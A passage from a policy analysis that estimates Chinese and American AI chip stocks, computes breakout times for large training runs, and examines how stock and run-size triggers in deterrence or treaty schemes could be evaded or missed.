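Procurement records are more precise but cover far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. This is solid evidence that smuggled chips reach institutions with ties to the Chinese military, but it is almost no help in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

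Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from remote access. The company rents computing power to Chinese customers and denies that its chips went to China. According to Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, inquiries were still under way in November. The chips belong under smuggling if they went to China, and under remote access if they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them. A count of only the chips on Chinese soil depends on which is true, but the broader definition may include them either way.

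### Official totals and later figures

China publishes its own total. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote an official from the industry ministry who put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The report doesn't give the number format, which makes a large difference:

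2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ per H100 in 16-bit) ≈ 2.6 million H100e

In 8-bit arithmetic, the same figure would equal only 1.3 million H100e. The 16-bit reading fits outside estimates better. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e in 16-bit. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips on Chinese soil at about that time was 1.8 million.

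The official figures don't fit together well. Growth of 146% implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. Capacity would then have had to grow by half in three months to reach the December figure, but by only another 63% in the following nine months. Perhaps a few very large sites opened late in 2025, or the two officials were counting different things. It is also unclear whether either total includes smuggled chips.

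These growth rates allow a rough update of ChinaTalk's count. If the stock on Chinese soil grew from 1.8 million H100e at either official rate, it reached between 3 and 3.6 million by the end of September 2026. The error in ChinaTalk's original total, a factor of about 1.7 on the high side, equals about seven months of growth at the yearly rate, which affects how much warning a rival would get.

Legal imports could change the total faster than any of this. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the waiting chips equal a third of those ChinaTalk counted on Chinese soil. Hong Kong is part of China but is a separate customs territory, so a stock trigger would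 need a rule for whether these chips count before they enter the mainland. If they don't, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to its counted stock with one administrative decision.

### Counting American chips

Chinese planners considering a stock trigger against the United States would find its chips much easier to count. The main sellers and the largest buyers are listed companies that report revenue and spending to shareholders, and the buyers have no need to smuggle chips.

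Epoch AI starts its count with chip sales. Its *AI chip sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to assign the chips to owners. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide. Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This is more than ChinaTalk's high estimate for all of China.

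A count by location gives almost the same answer. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two counts are close partly by coincidence, because the five companies keep some of their chips abroad, while smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own many of the chips in the United States.

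The location figures come from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that this method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the world's supply leaves through one place. The article also puts China's share at 18% by number of chips but 10% by computing power. A trigger that counted chips instead of H100e would make China's share look nearly twice as large.

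Some chips appear in both the US and Chinese totals. When a Chinese company rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI assigns them to Microsoft, while ChinaTalk includes them in China's remote access. Each method is reasonable for its purpose, but two governments negotiating limits would have to choose one, or the national totals could add up to more chips than exist.

### Sold chips and working chips

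The figure of 20 million H100e covers chips sold, and fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, well before they reach a data centre.

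The gap of 4 to 8 million chips is larger than most estimates of China's total stock. It is wide because sales are growing so fast that much of the stock is always new. A stock trigger covers idle chips too, so the sales figure is closer to the right one. Worn-out chips still need to be subtracted from it, and ChinaTalk's count of China's chips does not subtract them either.

No outside count of the American stock is as detailed for late 2026, but the stock is clearly growing. The United States received 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of the year, according to 何. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If companies sold some 13 million H100e in 2025 and sales kept growing at that rate, the world total will pass 50 million by the end of 2026, with well over 35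 million in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Parrack estimated in October that the United States had about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

A government that wants to carry out its threat needs to know where the chips are, which a national total doesn't show. To search for hidden sites, an analyst can estimate how many chips have entered the country, subtract the ones in known data centres, and look for the remainder.

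Far too much AI computing capacity is currently uncounted. Epoch AI's database of data centres probably misses more than half of the world's total, and most of the missing capacity is presumably in ordinary buildings that nobody has catalogued. Coverage of China is especially weak. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little.

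The uncertainty about smuggling could hide a secret site as large as Huawei's campus at Horinger. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate are 1.3 million H100e apart, which is sixteen times that campus's capacity.

Smuggled chips are also easier to hide from a satellite than Chinese-made ones, because the newest Nvidia chips need less than half as much electricity as Huawei's for the same computing power, so they need less cooling equipment.

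Some American policymakers want AI chips to have built-in location checks. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on such checks. In one version, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Such checks could help show whether chips sold to Malaysia are still there. They can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, and Huawei has no reason to build them into its own chips to help Washington.

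Huawei's chips may make China's stock harder to count. Chips made and installed in China never pass through a foreign port, so customs records will cover a smaller share of the stock as domestic production grows. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output in 2026 and to ease by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more.

The Chinese government probably knows much more about the country's chips than any outsider does. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power across the country. A foreign intelligence service with access to the ministry's records could replace much of the estimation above with a list, although the records might also omit a secret military site.

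## How quickly a stock of chips can become one large run

A large stock of chips is threatening mainly because its owner could turn it into a large training run. The size of the threat depends on breakout time, the time from a state's decision to start a forbidden run until the run is complete. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term more broadly, for the time an actor would need to carry out any prohibited AI activity, including making chips or building secret data centres. They think the time needed to build a secret data centre matters a great deal when states rely on threats of sabotage, and they list how long breakout time needs to be as an open question.

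### A formula for breakout time

The state first has to get its chips ready, and then the chips have to do the computing. The computing time follows from the formula for the size of a run, rearranged:

breakout time = preparation time + F / (N × p × u)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips the state diverts to it, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation.

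Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic) and a utilisation of 0.4. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day, so the run needs about 29 million chip-days. A state can supply them with a few chips for a long time or with many chips for a short time. With 280,000 H100e, the calculation is:

10²⁷ / (280,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 8.9 million seconds ≈ 103 days

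The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about the run and for larger numbers of chips, up to 2.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk's median estimate for China. The times do not include preparation.

| Assumptions about the run | 280,000 H100e | 1.4 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁷ FLOP, 16-bit, 40% utilisation** | **103 days** | **21 days** | **10 days** |
| Same, but 20% utilisation | 207 days | 41 days | 21 days |
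| Same, but 11% utilisation | 376 days | 75 days | 38 days |
| Same, but 8-bit arithmetic | 52 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Same, but 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Same, but 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,033 days | 207 days | 103 days |

A run ten times as large takes ten times as long, and halving the utilisation doubles the time.

Published H100e counts are based on 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI, for example, equates the 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger campus with 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ per H100e. The 8-bit row uses that speed, and the other rows use half of it because they assume 16-bit training. Halving the speed works for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

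Keeping utilisation at 40% may be difficult. The Information reported that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, was achieving only about 11%, according to someone who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that figure appallingly low but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Utilisation is low partly because chips are partly idle while researchers study the results of one job and plan the next. A state that put its chips on a single long run would have fewer such gaps, so it would probably achieve more than 11%.

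The formula also assumes that the state already knows how to train the model. Final runs account for only about a tenth of a leading developer's spending on R&D compute, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, and much of the rest pays for experiments. But a state could run its experiments in advance, in jobs too small to cross a run trigger, so they would add nothing to its breakout time.

### Chips in crates

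Someone has to install crated chips in racks, connect them to power and cooling, and wire them into a network. CoreWeave, as noted earlier, cut its installation time from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025. Most buyers are slower. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026) reports a survey of 824 people who make decisions about data centre chips. Of these, 62% needed at least four months to get from purchase to the first useful output, and only 6% took less than two. Those times start at purchase, so they may include a wait for delivery, which a state that already has the chips would not face.

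Crated chips also need a building before they can be used. The best-known example of fast construction is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Fortune (2024) reported Elon Musk's announcement that the company had brought 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days "from start to finish". According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months, and doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips took another 92 days. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI presumably didn't start with all 100,000 chips, but the 19-day figure suggests that preparing the site took much longer than preparing the first racks.

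xAI's speed is unusual. For American data centres, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of the roof and the start of operations, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

China may soon have 600,000 crated H200s, which are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Once installed, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 48 days. Colossus 1 has about 300 MW for 220,000 chips, and at that ratio the H200s would need about 820 MW, nearly five times the capacity of Horinger. If China had empty halls with that much power, the run could begin within weeks or a few months of the chips' arrival. If it had to build the halls, preparation would probably take most of a year or longer, and satellites could photograph the construction.

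### Chips already serving customers

Chips that already work together in a large cluster need much less preparation. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, the deal that left no trace in satellite images, shows how quickly a cluster can change users. The companies announced it on 6 May 2026, and Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the capacity would come online for Anthropic within the month. Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100e. A contract was therefore enough to transfer more computing power than a 103-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires, without moving any chips.

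This conversion went from training towards inference. xAI had promoted Colossus as a training system, while SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic planned to use it to improve service for paying subscribers. Converting it back should also be quick, because its chips are already connected by a network built for training. A cluster designed only to serve users might have slower connections between its chips and need rewiring.

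Scher and Thiergart think a developer could probably repurpose some specialized inference chips for training without significant effort, and they cite a demonstration with Amazon's Inferentia chip. They conclude that a stock of inference chips would be a credible sign of restraint only if manufacturers designed the chips to be especially bad at training.

The owner of a converted cluster gives up its commercial income. Anthropic reportedly pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, or about $4 billion over 103 days. For Colossus 1 alone, the investment bank Mirae Asset estimated annual revenue of $5–6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which would be about $1.5 billion over the same period. Either loss would be serious for a company, but a government that believed it was close to superintelligence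 would hardly hesitate over it.

Contracts could slow a private owner more than the lost income would. Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from xAI until June 2029. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, either company may leave the deal after the end of 2026, on 90 days' notice. Honouring such terms would add three months to the breakout time. A government with emergency powers could ignore them, although a rival might notice if a popular AI service suddenly slowed down or stopped accepting customers.

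### Chips scattered over many sites

Several sites in the United States are each big enough for a run of this size, but China's known sites are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei had 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Huawei's at Horinger had 81,000 in August. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 223 days at Zhangbei and 357 at Horinger. To finish in about three months, China would have to gather chips in one place or link several sites, unless it has a much larger site that outsiders have missed.

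Gathering chips from several sites means dismantling working clusters, transporting the servers and reinstalling them, so it takes at least as long as installing chips that are still in crates. Linking the sites avoids moving the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training across linked sites "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates the work, to distinguish it from projects in which many independent parties contribute chips. Epoch AI calls both "decentralized".

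Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, although it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation, but left Google out of the comparison because it was so good at training across sites.

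The loss of efficiency can be small. AIgazine reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of its single-site speed. At that efficiency, the 103-day run would take 108 days. Two sites are much easier to coordinate than dozens, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. According to AIgazine, Epoch AI found that such runs need not take much longer or cost much more, as long as the links between sites carry several petabits (10¹⁵ bits) per second.

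That condition probably matters more than the 4% loss. An ordinary internet connection carries a tiny fraction of a petabit per second, so a state would have to build the links before it could count on a short breakout time. Building them could take years, although they would also have innocent uses. Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before training across distant ones, which suggests that companies prefer a single site when they can build one. A state whose chips are already spread across many sites may prefer to link them.

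China may have started combining chips at different sites. According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the infrastructure vendor Introl, the country switched on a network in December 2025 that connects computing centres in 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The 98% figure is weak evidence about large runs, because a network could easily reach it on jobs that exchange little data and do far worse on one that has to keep hundreds of thousands of chips synchronized.

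### Why a state could not use its whole stock

The 10-day figure in the table assumes that every chip under Chinese control joins the same run. Many of them could not.

About 1 million of the 2.8 million H100e are abroad, and Chinese companies use them remotely. ChinaTalk doubts that these would be useful for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that delay shouldn't be a serious obstacle and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad probably matter more. Either way, the foreign owners could cut off access once they learned of the run. Another 450,000 H100e are smuggled chips. Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

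Without the remote and smuggled chips, China has almost 1.4 million H100e, enough to finish the run in about 21 days. But these chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and at least nine smaller Chinese designers, and mixing them in one run is inefficient. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Colossus 1 combines three generations of Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware, relying on the Mirae report, blames the mixture for xAI's 11% utilisation. The mixture is probably only part of the explanation, since the 11% figure, from The Information, was for about 500,000 chips and Colossus 1 has only some 220,000.

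China could avoid the problem by using one type of chip. By ChinaTalk's count, it has around 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, equal to 499,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, they would complete the run in 58 days. China's 1.5 million Nvidia H20s would take 129 days, and connecting that many slow chips would be harder than connecting fewer fast ones.

Huawei's chips might not reach 40% utilisation, and at 20% the run would take 116 days instead of 58. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. It still thinks training on Chinese chips is possible at a higher cost. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines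 whether that claim is plausible. Even if it is true, a run on all the 910Cs would use thirteen times as many chips.

Adding chips also brings diminishing returns. A training run is a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. More chips can share the work within a step, but eventually they spend most of their time exchanging results. A run on 2.8 million chips would not finish ten times as fast as one on 280,000, even if the chips were identical and all in one building.

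Electricity limits a state only if it moves its chips or takes them out of storage, because installed chips already have a power supply. At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt, gathering 1.4 million H100e in one place would take 2.9 gigawatts. The United States could probably supply that much. Epoch AI considered an American national project that requisitioned power for one very large site, and concluded that chips would be scarcer than electricity. Expanding the Abilene project to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, and expanding the Homer City project to the same size would take about 6% of Pennsylvania's.

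### Breakout time against response time

The table below adds preparation time to computing time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The preparation times are rough judgements based on the cases above. The figure for linked sites is the least certain, because no one is known to have linked so many chips across so many sites.

| Starting point | Preparation | Computing | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
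| 280,000 H100e in one cluster built for training, now serving users | 1–4 weeks | 15 weeks | 16–19 weeks |
| 600,000 crated H200s, with powered buildings ready | 3–13 weeks | 7 weeks | 10–20 weeks |
| 600,000 crated H200s, with no buildings | 4 months to 2 years | 7 weeks | 6 months to over 2 years |
| 1.4 million H100e at many sites, with fast links in place | 4–13 weeks | 3 weeks | 7–16 weeks |

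A rival has to detect the run, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision within these periods. Governments don't publish how long they would need, but Epoch AI's record of Horinger gives an idea of how long detection could take an observer who relies on commercial satellite images. One building there did not appear to be fully operational on 5 March 2026, but it was by the next image that Epoch AI lists for it, on 12 May. A 21-day run could have started and finished in the 68 days between. An intelligence agency can take pictures more often, but that would not help with a converted cluster that looks the same from outside before and after.

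A government also needs time to decide and act. During a 15-week run, it might be able to escalate one step at a time, but during a three-week run it would probably have to choose between a single covert attempt and an immediate open attack.

A run trigger leaves time for any of this only if its threshold is well below the size of the run that a government fears. If the feared run is 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 280,000 H100e would cross the threshold after 10 days, with 93 days left in the run, and 1.4 million would cross it after two days, with 19 left. But Grok 4 was already at about five times that threshold in 2025, so a trigger set that low would also catch ordinary commercial models.

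A trigger set at a fixed run size also gives less warning every year. In September 2024, the largest data centre was Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100e and would have needed 289 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2, with nearly 1.5 million H100e, would need about 20 days. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, which halves the time needed for a run of a given size.

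A stock trigger can give earlier warning, because a state has to acquire chips before it can divert them. A limit of about 289,000 H100e would guarantee that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 100 days of computing. Guaranteeing a year, the margin that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for, would require a limit of about 79,000, slightly less than Huawei has at Horinger alone. China passed both figures long ago and the United States is much further beyond them, so a stock trigger can no longer give early warning of runs this size.

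For larger runs, a stock trigger could still be useful. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about twenty times the size recent trends imply for the largest run of late 2026, would occupy all 2.8 million of China's H100e for nearly three years. To finish in a few months, China would have to expand its stock several times, and a rival would have a good chance of noticing the expansion.

A rival would have to detect changes in China's stock despite great uncertainty about its size. ChinaTalk's 90% range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. That 3 million gap is about ten times the number of chips needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so China could add or hide enough chips for several such runs without clearly changing the count. For a run of this size, the uncertainty makes little practical difference to breakout time, because the whole stock could in theory finish it in 6 days at the top of the range or 16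 at the bottom, and a rival would struggle to respond in either case. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take between 20 months and more than four years, a difference that could decide whether a government thinks it has to act now.

Even an exact count of chips would not show what their owner plans to use them for. DeepSeek, for example, plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at an inference site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100e, so these would add 78,000 H100e to China's stock. TechNode reports that they are only part of a project that should eventually use power on a gigawatt scale. A full gigawatt of the same chips would come to about 270,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 106 days. Switching them from inference to training might take only a few weeks and would not change the stock count.

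## How each trigger can be evaded or missed

A state can evade a trigger by hiding what it does, or by arranging its work so that the definition doesn't cover it. The second method is less reliable in deterrence than in law. A company that stays below a legal threshold on a technicality is safe from the regulator, but a foreign government can decide that two training jobs were really one. A technicality can still protect the evader, because leaders who aren't sure that a rival crossed the threshold may hesitate to attack, and their allies may refuse to back them.

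### Dividing a run into smaller ones

A developer could keep a training run below a size threshold by dividing it into smaller workloads that run in parallel at different cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this "compute structuring". Criminals sometimes do something similar when they split a large bank deposit into several small ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. Training methods that need less communication make compute structuring more feasible, although it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

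The parts of a split training run still have to exchange results, or the developer ends up with several small models instead of one large one. Slow connections waste some of the computation, so the evader needs more chips, and more people to maintain them, to get the same result. The evader also risks the methods not working at a much larger scale than has been tested publicly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the largest published run using one leading family of these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-thousandth of 10²⁷ FLOP.

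A regulator might uncover a training run split across several cloud providers by comparing their customer records. A foreign government can't demand those records, so it would need an insider or would have to notice the extra chips.

### Building on an existing model

A developer can also save computation by starting from an existing model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways of doing this, the simplest of which is to keep training an old model. Cumulative counting, which the EU and California use, addresses that in principle, but it also covers a huge number of trivial adjustments. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting later training only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute.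 They chose that figure because about 14.4% is the smallest increase that makes a statistically significant difference to a model's error rate.

Another method is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume distillation can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten, so a distillation run of 10²⁶ FLOP could deserve the same attention as an ordinary run of 10²⁷. But a distilled model doesn't normally surpass its teacher, so distillation is more useful for catching up with the leading models than for overtaking them.

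If a state distils a model from a teacher model that belongs to someone else, the owner may notice. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign. A state that uses its own teacher avoids this risk, but it first has to train the teacher, and that run counts towards the trigger too.

### Disputes over when a run ends

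Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that would be hard to assess under a trigger based on the size of a single training run. Cursor, an American company, built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This additional training used 85% of Composer's total compute. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the original run. An observer who counted only the first stage would miss most of the training. Counting both stages as one run would require deciding whether to attribute it to China or the United States.

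Cursor also keeps training Composer on its interactions with users and releases an improved version several times a day, so the training run has no obvious end date. If compute is added up across releases, any model that stays in service long enough will eventually cross the threshold, but if the count restarts with each release, no model ever will.

European regulators face a milder form of this problem. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that its one-third rule for modified models may be difficult to apply when the original model's training compute is unknown. A foreign intelligence agency usually wouldn't know that figure.

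Companies already train models continuously for commercial reasons, so doing so adds no burden for the developer, unlike dividing a run. A foreign government couldn't treat continuous training as a sign of bad faith, and it would probably need the developer's own compute records to tell how much compute the training had used in total.

### A gap in MIRI's cluster definition

A developer could evade a limit on training runs by splitting one run across many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large training runs and require states to register every cluster faster than 16 H100s, so that monitors know which machines to watch. Its definition of a cluster includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations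 during an AI pause* (2026) points out that banning distributed training doesn't necessarily make the ban enforceable. Each site could stay below the registration limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

The limit covered only speed, but training also needs memory. A site has to hold the model it is training, or share it with other sites and lose efficiency. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them could stay below the speed limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can.

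In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. States would now have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit. MIRI reported that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. In the full paper a month later, Rahman kept the fivefold figure but put the extra cost at roughly 50%. These numbers come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than its size. A determined government could probably afford the extra cost, but the extra sites may be a bigger problem because each one gives outsiders another chance to find the project.

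MIRI relies on three other ways of finding a secret network:

- **Chip consolidation.** When the treaty took effect, its members would locate and start tracking a very large share of existing AI chips, which would leave few to hide.
- **Whistleblowers.** Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and the evader could not be sure that all of them would keep quiet.
- **Challenge inspections.** The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might expose the rest.

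MIRI concludes that these methods together make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep the operation secret. Rahman rates them individually, and less favourably when the evader is a state, giving whistleblower programs "low" and chip registries and inspections "medium". Consolidation and inspections also require the rival's consent, so a government that used threats instead of a treaty would have to rely mainly on informants and its own spies.

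A stock trigger could have the same gap, because H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only speed. A state could stay below a limit set in H100e while choosing chips with more memory.

### Chips that escape the count

Hiding chips is the most direct way to evade a stock trigger. But the evader can't put hidden chips in a conspicuous campus, and chips scattered among small sites are harder to use together. The evader may also have to do without the manufacturer's repairs.

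Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, so one more of that size would hardly stand out. The amount of computation chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, which makes a hidden group of a given speed harder to detect by its power use. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply the other specialised components a data centre needs, but warn that inspectors would struggle to find a site that was underwater, or otherwise well hidden and tightly guarded. MIRI's draft treaty would add interviews with people who might know something, including cooling technicians and hardware vendors.

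Renting chips abroad is easier, and it was legal for Chinese companies until the rule change described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A stock trigger that counted only chips on Chinese soil would miss these rentals. The renter could be cut off, though, perhaps mid-run, and the owner knows who its customers are, at least on paper. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping these rentals after the release of another model, Kimi K3, drew attention to them. Evidence that emerges only after a model's release comes too late to stop the run that produced it.

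A third way to evade the trigger is to buy chips that fall outside the definition. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, China has two routes to Nvidia computing power, renting it and buying cards that comply with American export controls. A buyer that relies on weaker chips needs more of them, more electricity and more networking, and a surge in sales of an ordinary chip could reveal what it is doing. A government could catch more of these purchases by counting every chip above a low minimum speed, but it would then have to count far more machines, many of them unrelated to AI.

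### Buying before the line takes effect

Any announcement that a stock trigger is coming gives the rival a reason to acquire chips immediately. Something similar happened with a US trade rule in November 2026. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new American restrictions. Four days later, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) described the rule that restricted such rentals. The US government had been reviewing the practice since at least early August, so the companies had about three months' warning. The rule carried no threat of sabotage, but buyers facing a stock trigger would have the same incentive.

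Rushing to buy chips before a limit on national stock takes effect helps a country only if it can keep them. It probably could, because forcing a country to give up chips it already has (compellence) is harder than deterring it from buying more. Basing the limit on the country's stock at an earlier date would remove some of the incentive to rush, but enforcing that limit would be just as hard.

A buyer in a hurry may have to pay peak prices, and its chips lose value while they sit unused for lack of buildings and power. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by early November. Price rises like this can also alert the rival, as can large orders in chipmakers' accounts.

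### Salami-slicing

Delaney's point about salami-slicing applies to both triggers, since installed capacity and run size can each grow without a clear break, as they already do in ordinary commercial growth.

Epoch AI reports yearly growth rates equivalent to about 8% a month for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and 14% a month for the training compute of leading models. A published threshold would show which month's growth crossed the line, but that month's increase would be no more alarming than the one before, and leaders would have to risk a war over an increase of about 8%.

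Measurement errors also make both triggers easier to miss. Even Epoch AI's highest-graded estimates of training compute can be wrong by about eight months of growth, and ChinaTalk's total for China's chips by about seven. A state could therefore cross either threshold more than half a year before its rival was confident that it had.

Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot. Delaney also replies that a government can respond to small steps with small acts of sabotage, which would show the rival where the line is. Both replies suggest that the exact threshold may matter less than a willingness to act before the rival has gone far beyond it.

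### Danger that crosses neither line

A state might also build a dangerous system without evading anything. Arnold argues in the AI Frontiers article on observability that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress towards superintelligence. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites can't detect any of them.

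Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised Washington in January 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times higher, would have missed it, and so would the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. MIRI also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. At that rate, within two years a run just below 10²⁷ FLOP could produce a model that takes nearly 10²⁸ to train today.

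*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimates how much of each model's score on a broad test came from training compute, general progress in algorithms, and the developer's own techniques. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in algorithms was worth a factor of only 7.5.

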